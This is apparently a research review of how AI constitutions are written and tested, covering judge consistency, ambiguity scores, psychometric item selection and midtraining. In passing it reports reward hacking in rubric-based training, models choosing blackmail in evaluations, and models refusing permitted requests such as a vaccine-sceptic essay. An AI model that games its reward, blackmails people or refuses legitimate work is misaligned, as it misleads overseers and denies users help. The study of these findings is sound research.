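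Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract positive ideals. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates are framed negatively, compared with two of the ten with the lowest. But four of the top ten are nearly identical principles about not offending people from other cultures. The researchers also labelled the principle with the lowest win rate for both models as negative, and a rule against racism and sexism is in the bottom ten too.

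*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a theoretical case for prohibitions. It argues that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good answers vary endlessly with context, so training can suppress the errors and rely on the model's existing knowledge for the rest. It cites a result in which penalising wrong answers worked as well as full reinforcement learning. But this argument is about the training signal, not the wording of a principle. In the *C3AI* experiment, every pair included a rejected response for training to make less likely, whether the principle was worded positively or negatively.

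Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the reverse in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a rubric can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead. They trained models on medical and science questions, with a judge model marking each answer against a rubric. The share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for what an answer should contain, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for correctness or things to avoid. The content criteria carried 90.2% of the reward, so their greater improvement is unsurprising and is little evidence of which kind would be easier to learn if both had equal weight.

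Which side is right may depend on the norm. A judge can easily spot a medical dosage that should not be there. The ABC's rule is also a prohibition, but an answer can break it by leaving something out, and there is no limit to what could be left out. Classifying both rules as "negative" obscures this difference, which matters for training.

Another possible explanation is the training data. Requests for help with crimes give a model many chances to be cautious and few to respect somebody's right to rest. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested this kind of gap with a charter of seven rules. The models read documents about all seven, but the later fine-tuning examples required them to apply only five. Their scores on those five were about as high as the test allowed. On the other two, reading the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

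That fits the low win rates for principles about rights, but the second *C3AI* model, trained on only 15 of the 58 principles, followed omitted principles about as well as the model trained on all 58. Across the ten omitted principles with published results, the average win rate was 0.453 for the second model and 0.452 for the model trained on all 58. Leaving out the principle on medical caution did not make the second model less cautious about medicine, even though none of its 15 principles mentions the subject. The likely reason is that both models trained on the same conversations and the judge often picked the same response whatever the principle. If so, the models learned much more from the conversations and responses than from the text of any one principle.

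A win rate of 0.25 means that the judge usually preferred the baseline's responses. The existing responses used for training may have been plainer than those the baseline wrote. The baseline was also a capable model that had already been through preference training, so it may have already satisfied the principles with low win rates, such as friendliness. But that alone would put the win rate close to 0.5, because the judge would have to guess between two equally friendly models.

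The two measurements also used different conversations: agreement was measured on all three kinds, and adherence only on harmful requests. This can't fully explain the mismatch either, because the principle about the user's rights had one of the highest agreement rates on the harmlessness conversations alone, 61.6%, and its win rate was still 0.343.

To find out what a principle contributes, a developer would have to train several times with it and several times without it, and measure adherence in a way that depends less on one small judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measurement that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and compute how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap, which is the likelihood shift applied to the model's own answers, shrinks as the model learns to behave the same way with or without the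 rubric. Within each of four training runs, changes in the gap correlated with the scores from a panel of three strong judges at between 0.91 and 0.97. Each correlation follows one model over time, so nobody yet knows whether the gap at the start of training would rank principles by how well a model will learn them.

### Specific and general principles

The clearest test of how a principle's text affects training is an older one. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wanted to discourage five traits in what a model says, including a stated desire for power and an insistence on having its own identity. They wrote four principles for each trait, used a judge model to label pairs of responses by those principles, and trained a preference model on the labels. They then repeated this with the same questions and responses but with nine general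 principles about what is good for humanity, so any difference between the two preference models had to come from the principles.

The general principles did slightly worse on the targeted traits and better on ordinary harmfulness. Their weakest result was on self-identity, where the preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a claim to an identity is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. Drawing on this work, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and that any bias this introduces is hard to notice before people use the model.

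Later evidence that specific rules work better than general ones is weaker than it looks. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), simulated agents scored 0.249 under instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 0.556 under rules such as depositing resources immediately. But an evolutionary search selected those rules for their high score, so the rules differ from the general instructions in content as well as specificity.

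The older experiment also shows that judge-based diagnostics can't tell us whether a particular model will learn from the judge's labels. Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes on the same labels from one judge. With the general principles, only the largest, at 175 billion parameters, learned to recognise the traits well. With the specific ones, performance also jumped between 52 and 175 billion. The judge's rate of agreement with people would have been the same in all five cases, because it depends on the judge and the responses, not on the model being trained. The exact sizes probably don't carry over to current models.

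## Whether different models read the same principle the same way

A different judge model might have ranked the principles in *C3AI* differently, and the same judge might have given some different verdicts on a second run. Either inconsistency limits how well a diagnostic can predict the results of training.

### How inconsistency limits a forecast

In psychology, the reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from stable differences rather than noise. If a diagnostic has reliability ρ₁ and the measure of adherence after training has reliability ρ₂, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe between them is

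observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

If the principles' true scores on a diagnostic have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation, the diagnostic's reliability is 0.5. If the adherence scores are equally noisy, the measured correlation would be only 0.5 even if the true scores predicted true adherence perfectly. The likelihood shift doesn't use a judge, but part of this limit still applies to it because developers usually measure adherence with a judge.

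Judging four times as many conversations would halve the noise to 1.5 points and raise the reliability to 0.8. But if two judges read a principle differently, collecting more verdicts from one of them only measures that judge's reading more precisely. The difference between judges matters mainly when a developer tests principles with a cheap judge and trains with a better one. If the same judge also labels the training data, the model learns from the reading that was tested.

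### Agreement within and between models

Clifford and colleagues measured both kinds of inconsistency. They took 60 principles that six language models had proposed as explanations of people's preferences. All six models then looked at pairs of responses from three public datasets and decided whether a principle applied and, if so, which response it favoured. They repeated this with 60 improved principles from their filtering and rewriting procedure.

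| Comparison | Agreement on whether the principle applies | Agreement on which response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, improved principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |

The last column includes only cases where both models, or both runs, found that the principle applied. Guessing would give about 50% agreement there. A model that gave its usual verdict 89% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise would agree with itself across two runs in about 80% of cases.

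Noise seems to cause more of the disagreement between models than real differences in interpretation do, although Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial portion to interpretation. In their data, different models disagreed about the favoured response in 27.8% of cases, but a single model disagreed with itself in 19.5%. Models with the same usual verdicts and equal noise would still disagree 19.5% of the time, so different readings account for only about 8 of the 28 percentage points. Taking the majority verdict from three runs would raise a model's agreement with itself to about 93%, if the noise were the same for every pair of responses. It would help less if the noise came mostly from pairs where the model is almost equally likely to favour either response.

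The improved principles did little to improve agreement between models. Many contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user has asked for brevity. Clifford and colleagues think that the improved principles are less ambiguous but more complex, and that the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, had trouble with them. Averaging their published figures supports this. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 81.1% to 77.4% in comparisons involving that model, but only from 83.7% to 82.7% in the others. A developer should therefore test the wording on the judge that will do the labelling.

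### Measuring ambiguity

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compared five judge models on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's early constitution, using 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Small individual differences can produce frequent splits, since five judges who each independently departed from a shared verdict 11% of the time would fail to be unanimous in 44% of cases. But for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges split in more than 85% of conversations. Most conversations have nothing to do with humanity's benefit, so the judges probably differed over whether a response that never mentions it, such as a recipe, breaks the rule.

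He et al. also searched for wordings that different readers would apply the same way. They gave one judge model twelve different instructions for interpreting rules, adapted from legal practice, and measured how much its verdicts disagreed. The disagreement score is zero when all twelve verdicts match and one when they split evenly. Changing "discourage and oppose torture" to "not promote or condone torture", in a rule that also covers slavery and cruelty, cut the score from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but a cooking recipe clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, because it does nothing to discourage torture. The judge's verdicts may have become consistent because nearly every response now passes, which would make the rule useless as a pass-or-fail reward.

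A judge's own indecision and disagreement between judges call for different remedies, and Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a formula that separates them. Let x be the probability that a particular judge finds a violation in a given case, and x̄ the average of x over all the judges. The ambiguity score for the case is

4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

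The first term on the right is indecision and the second is disagreement. Dong and colleagues estimate x by asking each judge both whether a rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it, but a developer could also run each judge several times. Suppose three judges assess an answer that leaves out a press statement, and in 90%, 80% and 10% of their runs, respectively, they find that it breaks the ABC's rule on misleading the audience. The score is 0.96, with 0.45 from indecision and 0.51 from disagreement. More runs would establish each judge's usual verdict, but to bring the third judge into line with the other two, the developer would have to decide which reading is right and change the wording or the instructions.

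Dong and colleagues used simulated readers to compute this score for 20 university policies on speech, and it correlated at 0.48 with the same score computed from people's judgements. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. A developer therefore needs verdicts on concrete cases, and even those only moderately predict where people will disagree.

### The same rule alone and in a list

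A judge may also read a rule differently when other rules surround it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's model spec. Each judge assessed every rule separately, then all the rules together in a single response. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and the judge was nearly always more lenient when given the whole list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all the rules.

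Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list of rules conflicts with its verdicts on the individual rules. The list counts as broken if any one rule is broken. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this rise occurs because more rules give a judge more chances to err. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time would flag at least one of the 57 in 68% of conversations. But random errors would not explain why the judges were consistently more lenient with the full list. Two revised lists with explicit priorities and exemptions made about a fifth of the conversations consistent and made 4% inconsistent.

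A diagnostic computed for one principle at a time suits training in which the judge is also given one principle at a time, as in Bai and colleagues' original method. When the judge is given a whole constitution, the diagnostic may overstate how strictly the judge will apply the principle.

### Stress-testing a published specification

Disagreement between models can also help to find faults in a specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values from a taxonomy of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they had language models write a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values. They then added versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other, which gave more than 410,000 usable requests. In one request,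 a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, which strongly opposes the value, to 6, which strongly favours it. The researchers used these scales to score the models' answers. For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores on each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Six models scoring 2 and six scoring 5 would just reach that threshold.

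To link disagreement to the text, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three judge models read the whole document and voted on each answer, which failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 requests.

| Result | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
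|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative about the specification, because when five models give very different answers and none complies, the text may allow no acceptable answer. In further samples grouped by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share of requests where all five failed rose from 0.7% in the group with the least disagreement to 9.7% in the group with the most.

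Even at the high end, though, at least one model complied with about 90% of the requests. High disagreement helps identify cases to examine, but it doesn't establish that the text is at fault. Zhang and colleagues found real contradictions in the examples they examined, such as a request where helping would break safety rules and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions. They don't report how many of the failures came from the text and how many from models that failed to follow it. Requests that put pressure on a model could also produce disagreement and violations even if the specification were perfectly clear.

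The method can find gaps as well as contradictions. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges passed all the answers, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones. But disagreement between models can't reveal a problem that affects them all the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification calls for presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

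The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Judges applying the ABC's rule would also have to decide whether a misleading omission makes an answer inaccurate.

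### Clear principles that conflict

Two principles can conflict even when each is perfectly clear. For example, two principles might be applied to the same 100 pairs of responses, with every judge agreeing on every verdict. Each principle favours the first response in 50 pairs and the second in the other 50, and each matches people's choices half the time. The two principles could still favour the same response in every pair or opposite responses in every pair. Their coverage, consistency and human agreement rates would be identical either way, so scoring each principle separately could not reveal the conflict. If they always conflicted and training drew on each equally often, each response would win half its comparisons, and the preference model would have no basis for scoring one above the other.

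Finding conflicts between principles requires applying them to the same responses and comparing the results. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between paired responses from two datasets about harm, applying each of 21 principles separately. They recorded a consensus if the principles that led to a choice all led to the same one, a conflict if any two led to different choices, and indifference if none led to a choice. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

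Some of these conflicts may be noise. If each verdict had an 11% chance of being wrong, two principles that should always favour the same response would appear to conflict about 20% of the time. GPT-4o could answer that neither response was better, which probably prevented some false conflicts, but a single wrong verdict among the 21 could still create one. Repeated runs would show which conflicts persist.

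A list of 57 rules has 1,596 pairs of rules, but checking them all takes few extra judgements, because one verdict per rule on each pair of responses is enough. Rewriting the principles may not remove a conflict. Buyl and colleagues point out that making principles more specific can reduce conflict but leave more cases that no principle covers. Stating which principle takes priority deals with the conflict directly.

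### Training on inconsistent verdicts

None of these studies tested whether inconsistent readings of a principle before training predict weak adherence to it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement among already trained models, and Liao and colleagues left the effect of judges' inconsistency on training to future work.

The answer may depend on the training method. In preference training, random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. If a judge picks response A over response B 89% of the time, the standard preference model learns a score gap of ln(0.89/0.11), or about 2.1, so A still scores higher. With a pass-or-fail reward, errors can create a signal where there should be none. If all four rollouts in a group should pass and each has an 11% chance of failing by mistake, 37% of such groups will contain at least one wrongly failed rollout, and training will make that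 rollout less likely.

High consistency doesn't guarantee adherence either. A judge that always reads the ABC's rule as a ban on false statements would be perfectly consistent. A model could learn that reading well and would still mislead people by leaving things out.

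## Choosing principles the way psychologists choose test items

Psychologists building a test usually write more questions, called items, than they need, try them on a sample of people and keep those with the best statistics. Kyrychenko and colleagues treated principles as items and used a method from psychology to shorten two lists of them before any training.

### Difficulty and discrimination

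In the invented results below, six people answer five questions, and 1 marks a correct answer. The last three rows describe each question.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Eva | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
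| Pass rate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | |
| Upper-lower index | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | |
| Item-rest correlation | – | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.30 | |

Psychologists measure difficulty by the pass rate, so Q4 is the hardest question here. Q1 can't be used to tell the six people apart, because everyone passes it.

Discrimination is how well an item separates people who do well on the test from people who do badly. The upper-lower index is the number of passes in the highest-scoring group minus the number in the lowest-scoring group, divided by the size of one group. The table compares the top two people with the bottom two, but with a larger sample psychologists often use the top and bottom 27%. *Item Discrimination Indices* (Linacre, 2002) gives the usual cut-offs, which date from 1954. An index of 0.4 or more is high, and one below 0.2 is low.

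The item-rest correlation is the correlation between passing an item and the total score on all the other items. Leaving the item out of the total can make a big difference on a short test. Q3 has a correlation of 0.44 with the full total but zero with the score on the other four questions. Its upper-lower index of 0.5 looks good only because the totals that define the two groups include Q3. Q5's negative item-rest correlation means that people who do better on the other questions pass it less often, so a psychologist would suspect a wrong answer key or a question that tests some other skill.

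Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, explain how test developers use item difficulty and discrimination. Developers choose the items with the highest discrimination, provided the set still covers the intended content, and match the difficulty to the test's purpose. A test meant to spread out everyone's scores needs items of medium difficulty, while a test for awarding a few scholarships needs hard ones. Linacre adds that an item with extremely high discrimination may only repeat what the other items already measure.

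### Item response curves

Pass rates and correlations both depend on who took the test. A question that half of a school class can answer may be trivial for university students, and discrimination tends to come out higher in a more varied sample. Item response theory tries to separate the item from the sample by giving each item a curve:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Someone whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of passing, and increasing b moves the whole curve towards higher abilities. The value of a sets how steeply the curve rises. If a is 2, a person one unit below b passes 12% of the time and a person one unit above passes 88%. If a is 0.5, the same two people pass 38% and 62% of the time. When a is 1, this is the formula a preference model uses to compare two responses, with the person and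 the item in place of the responses.

An item gives the most information about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. The amount is a²P(1 − P), so for people whose ability equals b, an item with a = 2 gives 16 times as much information as one with a = 0.5.

Estimating a and b takes a lot of data. Hambleton and Jones suggest more than 500 people in general, compared with 200 to 500 for the simpler statistics. Linacre describes a feedback loop that destabilizes estimates of a. Passing a highly discriminating item raises a person's estimated ability, which makes the item look even more discriminating. Software has to impose limits to stop this.

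The instability is serious for language models because there are so few of them to test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these curves to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, treating each benchmark question as an item. To check the estimates, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated the same items again in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Anyone who picks the principles with the best statistics from a small sample should expect a similar drop, because some got their high values by luck.

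### What takes the place of the people

When principles are the items, something else has to take the place of the people, and the choice changes what the statistics mean.

| In place of people | What counts as a pass | A difficult principle | A principle with high discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The judge, using the principle, picks the response people preferred | Often disagrees with people | Agrees with people in the same conversations as the other principles do |
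| Responses | The response satisfies the principle | Few responses satisfy it | Mostly satisfied by responses that also satisfy the other principles |
| Models | The model follows the principle | Few models follow it | Mostly followed by models that also follow the other principles |

Kyrychenko and colleagues used conversations in place of test takers. A conversation has no ability to measure, so its total score is the number of principles under which the judge picked the response that people preferred. This total will be high when one response is obviously better than the other. A principle therefore has high discrimination if it leads the judge to the obviously better response, which favours general instructions such as "Choose the response that provides the better answer". The ABC's rule on misleading the audience would probably have low discrimination, because it matters in few conversations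 and can favour the less popular response.

Responses are the natural choice for reinforcement learning because it compares several responses from one model. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) fit item response curves to such responses in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

Statistics across models come closer to predicting what a new model will learn. If few models follow a principle even though many developers have trained for it, it is probably hard to teach. But a low pass rate could also mean that nobody has tried. Small samples also make these statistics unreliable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports item-rest correlations across ten models for 30 test scenarios, most of them about personal troubles such as loneliness or burnout. It counts 23 of the 30 as excellent because they reach 0.4, but with so few models, a scenario unrelated to the others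 would reach 0.4 about one time in eight.

A norm with low or negative discrimination can still be worth keeping. The usual item response models assume all the items measure one ability, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In a test made up mostly of harmful requests, a principle against needless refusals would therefore have negative discrimination, and a psychologist following the usual rules would drop it. A developer might want to keep it because the other principles push the model toward refusing.

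### Selecting principles from a graph

Kyrychenko and colleagues selected principles using the connections between items, a newer method than selecting by difficulty or discrimination. The method starts from a table with a row for each of the 1,800 conversations and a column for each of the 185 principles. An entry is 1 if the judge, using that principle, picked the response people preferred, and 0 otherwise.

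The researchers say that one could instead enter 1 whenever the judge picked the first response, which would require no human preferences. They are nearly right, because under either coding, two principles' entries match when, and only when, the principles lead the judge to the same response. The correlation does change because the column averages change, but by less than 0.03 for two positively related principles at the average agreement rate of 57.8%. The method therefore selects principles that lead the judge to the same responses and makes almost no use of what people preferred.

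If each of two principles favors the first response in half of the conversations, their correlation is 2s − 1, where s is the share of conversations in which they favor the same response. A correlation of 0.5 means they favor the same response in 75% of conversations.

The selection has four steps:

1. Build a graph in which each principle is a point and a link between two points shows how closely the judge's choices under them go together.
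2. Remove redundant principles, using unique variable analysis.
3. Find clusters of closely linked principles, using exploratory graph analysis.
4. Repeat the clustering on 500 resamples of the conversations, and keep the principles that are stable and well connected.

Unique variable analysis looks for pairs of points that have a strong link and also share neighbours. Writing a_ij for the link between principles i and j, and k_i for the sum of the sizes of all of i's links, the overlap between them is

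overlap = (a_ij + Σ a_iu a_uj) / (min(k_i, k_j) + 1 − |a_ij|)

where the sum runs over every other principle u. Suppose two principles have a link of 0.3, and each has one other link, also of 0.3. If those other links lead to the same third principle, the overlap is 0.39/1.3 = 0.30. If they lead to different principles, it is 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. The usual cut-off is 0.25, which *Performance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-4 (PHQ-4) in four latin American countries* also uses to look for redundant questions in a short screening test for anxiety and depression. Only the first pair would count as redundant.

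Golino and Epskamp (2017) introduced the clustering method in *Exploratory graph analysis* to find out how many separate things a questionnaire measures. In their version, a link is the correlation that remains between two items after controlling for all the others, and a penalty called the graphical lasso sets the weakest links to zero. An algorithm then finds the clusters by taking short random walks along the links, which tend to stay among closely linked items. As *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* points out, the method does not assume that a hidden trait causes the items in a cluster to correlate.

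Each resample draws conversations at random from the original set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. A principle's stability is the share of resamples in which it lands in its usual cluster. Kyrychenko and colleagues required a stability above 0.9 and a loading above 0.25. The loading measures how strongly a principle connects to the rest of its cluster. *Identifying the neurodevelopmental and psychiatric signatures of genomic disorders*, which applied the same technique to psychiatric data, used a lower stability threshold of 0.75.

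The procedure cut the 185 principles to 14. For the training experiment, the researchers ran it again on the 58 principles in Anthropic's early constitution, using 300 conversations about harmful requests that they kept out of the training data. This second run left 15 principles. All 58 were also among the 185, but 13 of these 15 were not on the earlier list of 14. Whether a principle survives evidently depends a good deal on the conversations and on the other principles in the pool.

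### Clusters that follow the source lists

Kyrychenko and colleagues found six clusters and interpret them as underlying themes, but this seems doubtful because the clusters follow the lists the principles came from. The principles from a public consultation share one cluster, whether the public mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with them. The nine principles about the good of humanity are together in another, and so are the 57 specific items from a questionnaire about values. Nearly all of Anthropic's principles fall into two clusters of their own, and the few exceptions have the same wording as principles on other lists.

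Meaning alone can't explain this. One principle favours the response that "presents less of an overall threat to humanity", and another has "indicates" instead of "presents". They came from different lists and are in different clusters, although unique variable analysis would probably flag them as redundant.

Principles on the same list share a style of wording, which might affect the judge. The order of the responses could also explain the clusters. The judge saw each pair in random order, but if the software drew that order once for each list, any bias towards option A would have made principles from the same list look alike. Judging the same conversations again with the order reversed would show whether the clusters remain.

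### Training on 58 principles and on 15

The researchers measured adherence and also used standard benchmarks to compare the models trained on 58 principles and on 15. Higher scores are better except for exaggerated refusal, which measures how often a model turns down harmless requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

| Benchmark | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
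|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated refusal | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Training on either list produced most of the improvement in safety. The model trained on the 15 principles did clearly better only on jailbreaks, and the other differences between the two trained models are three percentage points or less. The gap on GSM8K is about 11 of its 1,319 problems, well within sampling error. Both trained models also refused fewer harmless requests than the starting model, so training did not just make them more cautious in general.

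Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that the graph method produced an effective constitution from 15 of the original 58 principles (26%). The results suggest that a developer could drop the other 43 without obvious harm. They don't show that the method picked the right 15, because nobody trained a model on 15 principles chosen at random. A random set might have done as well, since the adherence results suggest that the training conversations mattered more than the list of principles. A shorter list also gives each principle more training data, about 749 conversations instead of 194, whichever principles are on it.

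Each list also had only one training run, so the gap of ten percentage points in jailbreak resistance could be chance variation between runs.

Random selection can be hard to beat. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared selected benchmark questions with random ones. They chose 25 questions for each of three abilities, drew 100 random sets with the same size and mix of benchmarks, and used each set to estimate the scores of models they had held back.

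| Ability | Error with selected questions | Error with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Recognising harm in context | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Selection reduced the error by about a quarter for the first ability and hardly at all for the third. In a related test, the researchers let an algorithm choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. With ten questions, this beat random choice on several individual benchmarks, but with 50, random choice was at least as good on five of the eight.

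Random sets can also confirm that a selection method works. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaires from their wording alone, shortened a personality test to the five items most central to each trait. Agreement between the items' groupings and the intended traits rose from 0.527 to 0.810, where 1 is perfect. Random sets of five items per trait scored lower, so shortening the test didn't account for all of the improvement.

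The same check on a constitution would take more computing, because every random set needs its own training run. With 19 random sets of 15 principles, the selected set would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first if selection made no difference. Even five random sets would show whether 0.679 was unusual.

### Would another judge have selected the same principles?

Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that a different judge model might give different results. An experiment with personality questions gives some idea of how much they could change. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, had two language models write 32,000 such questions, then narrowed the set by unique variable analysis, exploratory graph analysis and resampling. The links between questions came from text embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning.

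When Brooks changed only the embedding model, the resulting 40-item questionnaires had a median of 6 items in common, not much more than chance would produce. Each set of 400 questions had 20 questions on each of 20 topics, so two questionnaires that each took two random questions per topic would share 4 items on average. Every questionnaire that could be assessed still covered all 20 topics, and the embedding models broadly agreed on which questions were similar. The final selection was unstable because it depended on small differences between items with nearly equal scores.

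That may matter less for a questionnaire than for a constitution, because two questions about curiosity are more or less interchangeable, but a rule on privacy can't replace a rule on medical advice. A developer can test the stability of a selection without training a model, by running the procedure with two or three judge models and comparing the lists.

### What the method kept

Four of the 15 selected principles are about cultural sensitivity. They are instructions to choose the response least likely to offend a non-western audience, a non-western cultural tradition, people with a non-western education or background, and people from a less industrialised, rich or capitalist country. The original 58 principles included only these four on cultural sensitivity, so the step meant to remove redundant principles removed none of them. Their share of the list rose from 7% to 27%, and the number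 of training conversations judged with them rose from about 770 to about 3,000. The shorter list has no principle on privacy, conspiracy theories, or medical, legal or financial advice.

Four near-copies may survive because they weaken one another's links. A link measures the correlation that remains between two principles after allowing for all the others. If two principles have no other connections, their overlap equals their correlation and reaches the cut-off of 0.25 when the judge picks the same response in 62.5% of conversations. If four principles are equally similar, each link shrinks to ρ/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is their correlation, and the overlap reaches 0.25 only when the judge picks the same response in 75% of conversations. When a list has many versions of one norm, the method can therefore miss redundancy that a person reading the list would notice at once.

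The 14 principles selected from the list of 185 include two that few developers would choose. "Risk Embrace" favours the response that "supports the user in taking risks that make life exciting". "Influence Maximization" favours one that helps the user gain "the power to make people do what the user wants". None of the 14 mentions honesty or privacy, although the full list had several on honesty and two that covered privacy. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on these 14.

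The method could not have screened out such principles, because a principle's centrality in the graph doesn't depend on whether it is desirable. A judge that followed instructions perfectly would pick opposite responses under "Choose the least harmful response" and "Choose the most harmful response", so the two principles would have equally strong links to every other principle, but with opposite signs. A method that counts only the strength of links would rate them as equally central. Developers therefore have to decide which norms they want before they run the analysis, and use it only to choose between ways of expressing them.

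### Teaching the central values first

Researchers have also used centrality to decide the order in which a model reads about norms. In August 2026, one group reported an alignment midtraining experiment on models with 120 billion parameters. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and used text embeddings to compute each value's average similarity to the others. They then divided the values into four clusters, ranked from most to least central. Broad ethical values came first, with an average similarity of 0.632, and honesty came last, with 0.578. The ranking therefore rests on small differences.

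The group generated 394 million tokens of training documents about the values. Some models were trained on the central values first, while others were trained on everything in mixed order. A comparison model was trained without any constitutional documents. Models trained on the documents chose blackmail about 18 percentage points less often than the comparison model, and this difference persisted after further training. The order of the documents had little or no lasting effect, so the researchers concluded that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure, though they think the result on ordering needs more study. The benefit of the documents may not be general. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about well-behaved AI systems gave about the same scores on realistic tests as training on documents about badly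 behaved ones.

Every model that read the documents in the ordering experiment read about all 40 values, so the experiment doesn't test whether choosing values by centrality is a good way to shorten a constitution. Testing that would require leaving out the least central values, which in this ranking include honesty.

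## How item selection goes wrong, and what each failure means for a constitution

Psychologists have chosen test items by their statistics for about a century and have documented several ways this goes wrong. Their evidence comes from exams and questionnaires, so this section's claims about principles are inferences. But much of the arithmetic is the same whether the rows of a table are students or a model's responses.

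### High discrimination from an unwanted trait

Test constructors usually keep the items with the highest discrimination, but an unusually high value can mean that an item also measures something else. *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993) describes a German listening test for Dutch students. The developer, John de Jong, also gave it to native speakers of the same age, and one item separated the two groups unusually well. De Jong deleted that item, which used a conversation about German politics, a subject the German students already knew something about.

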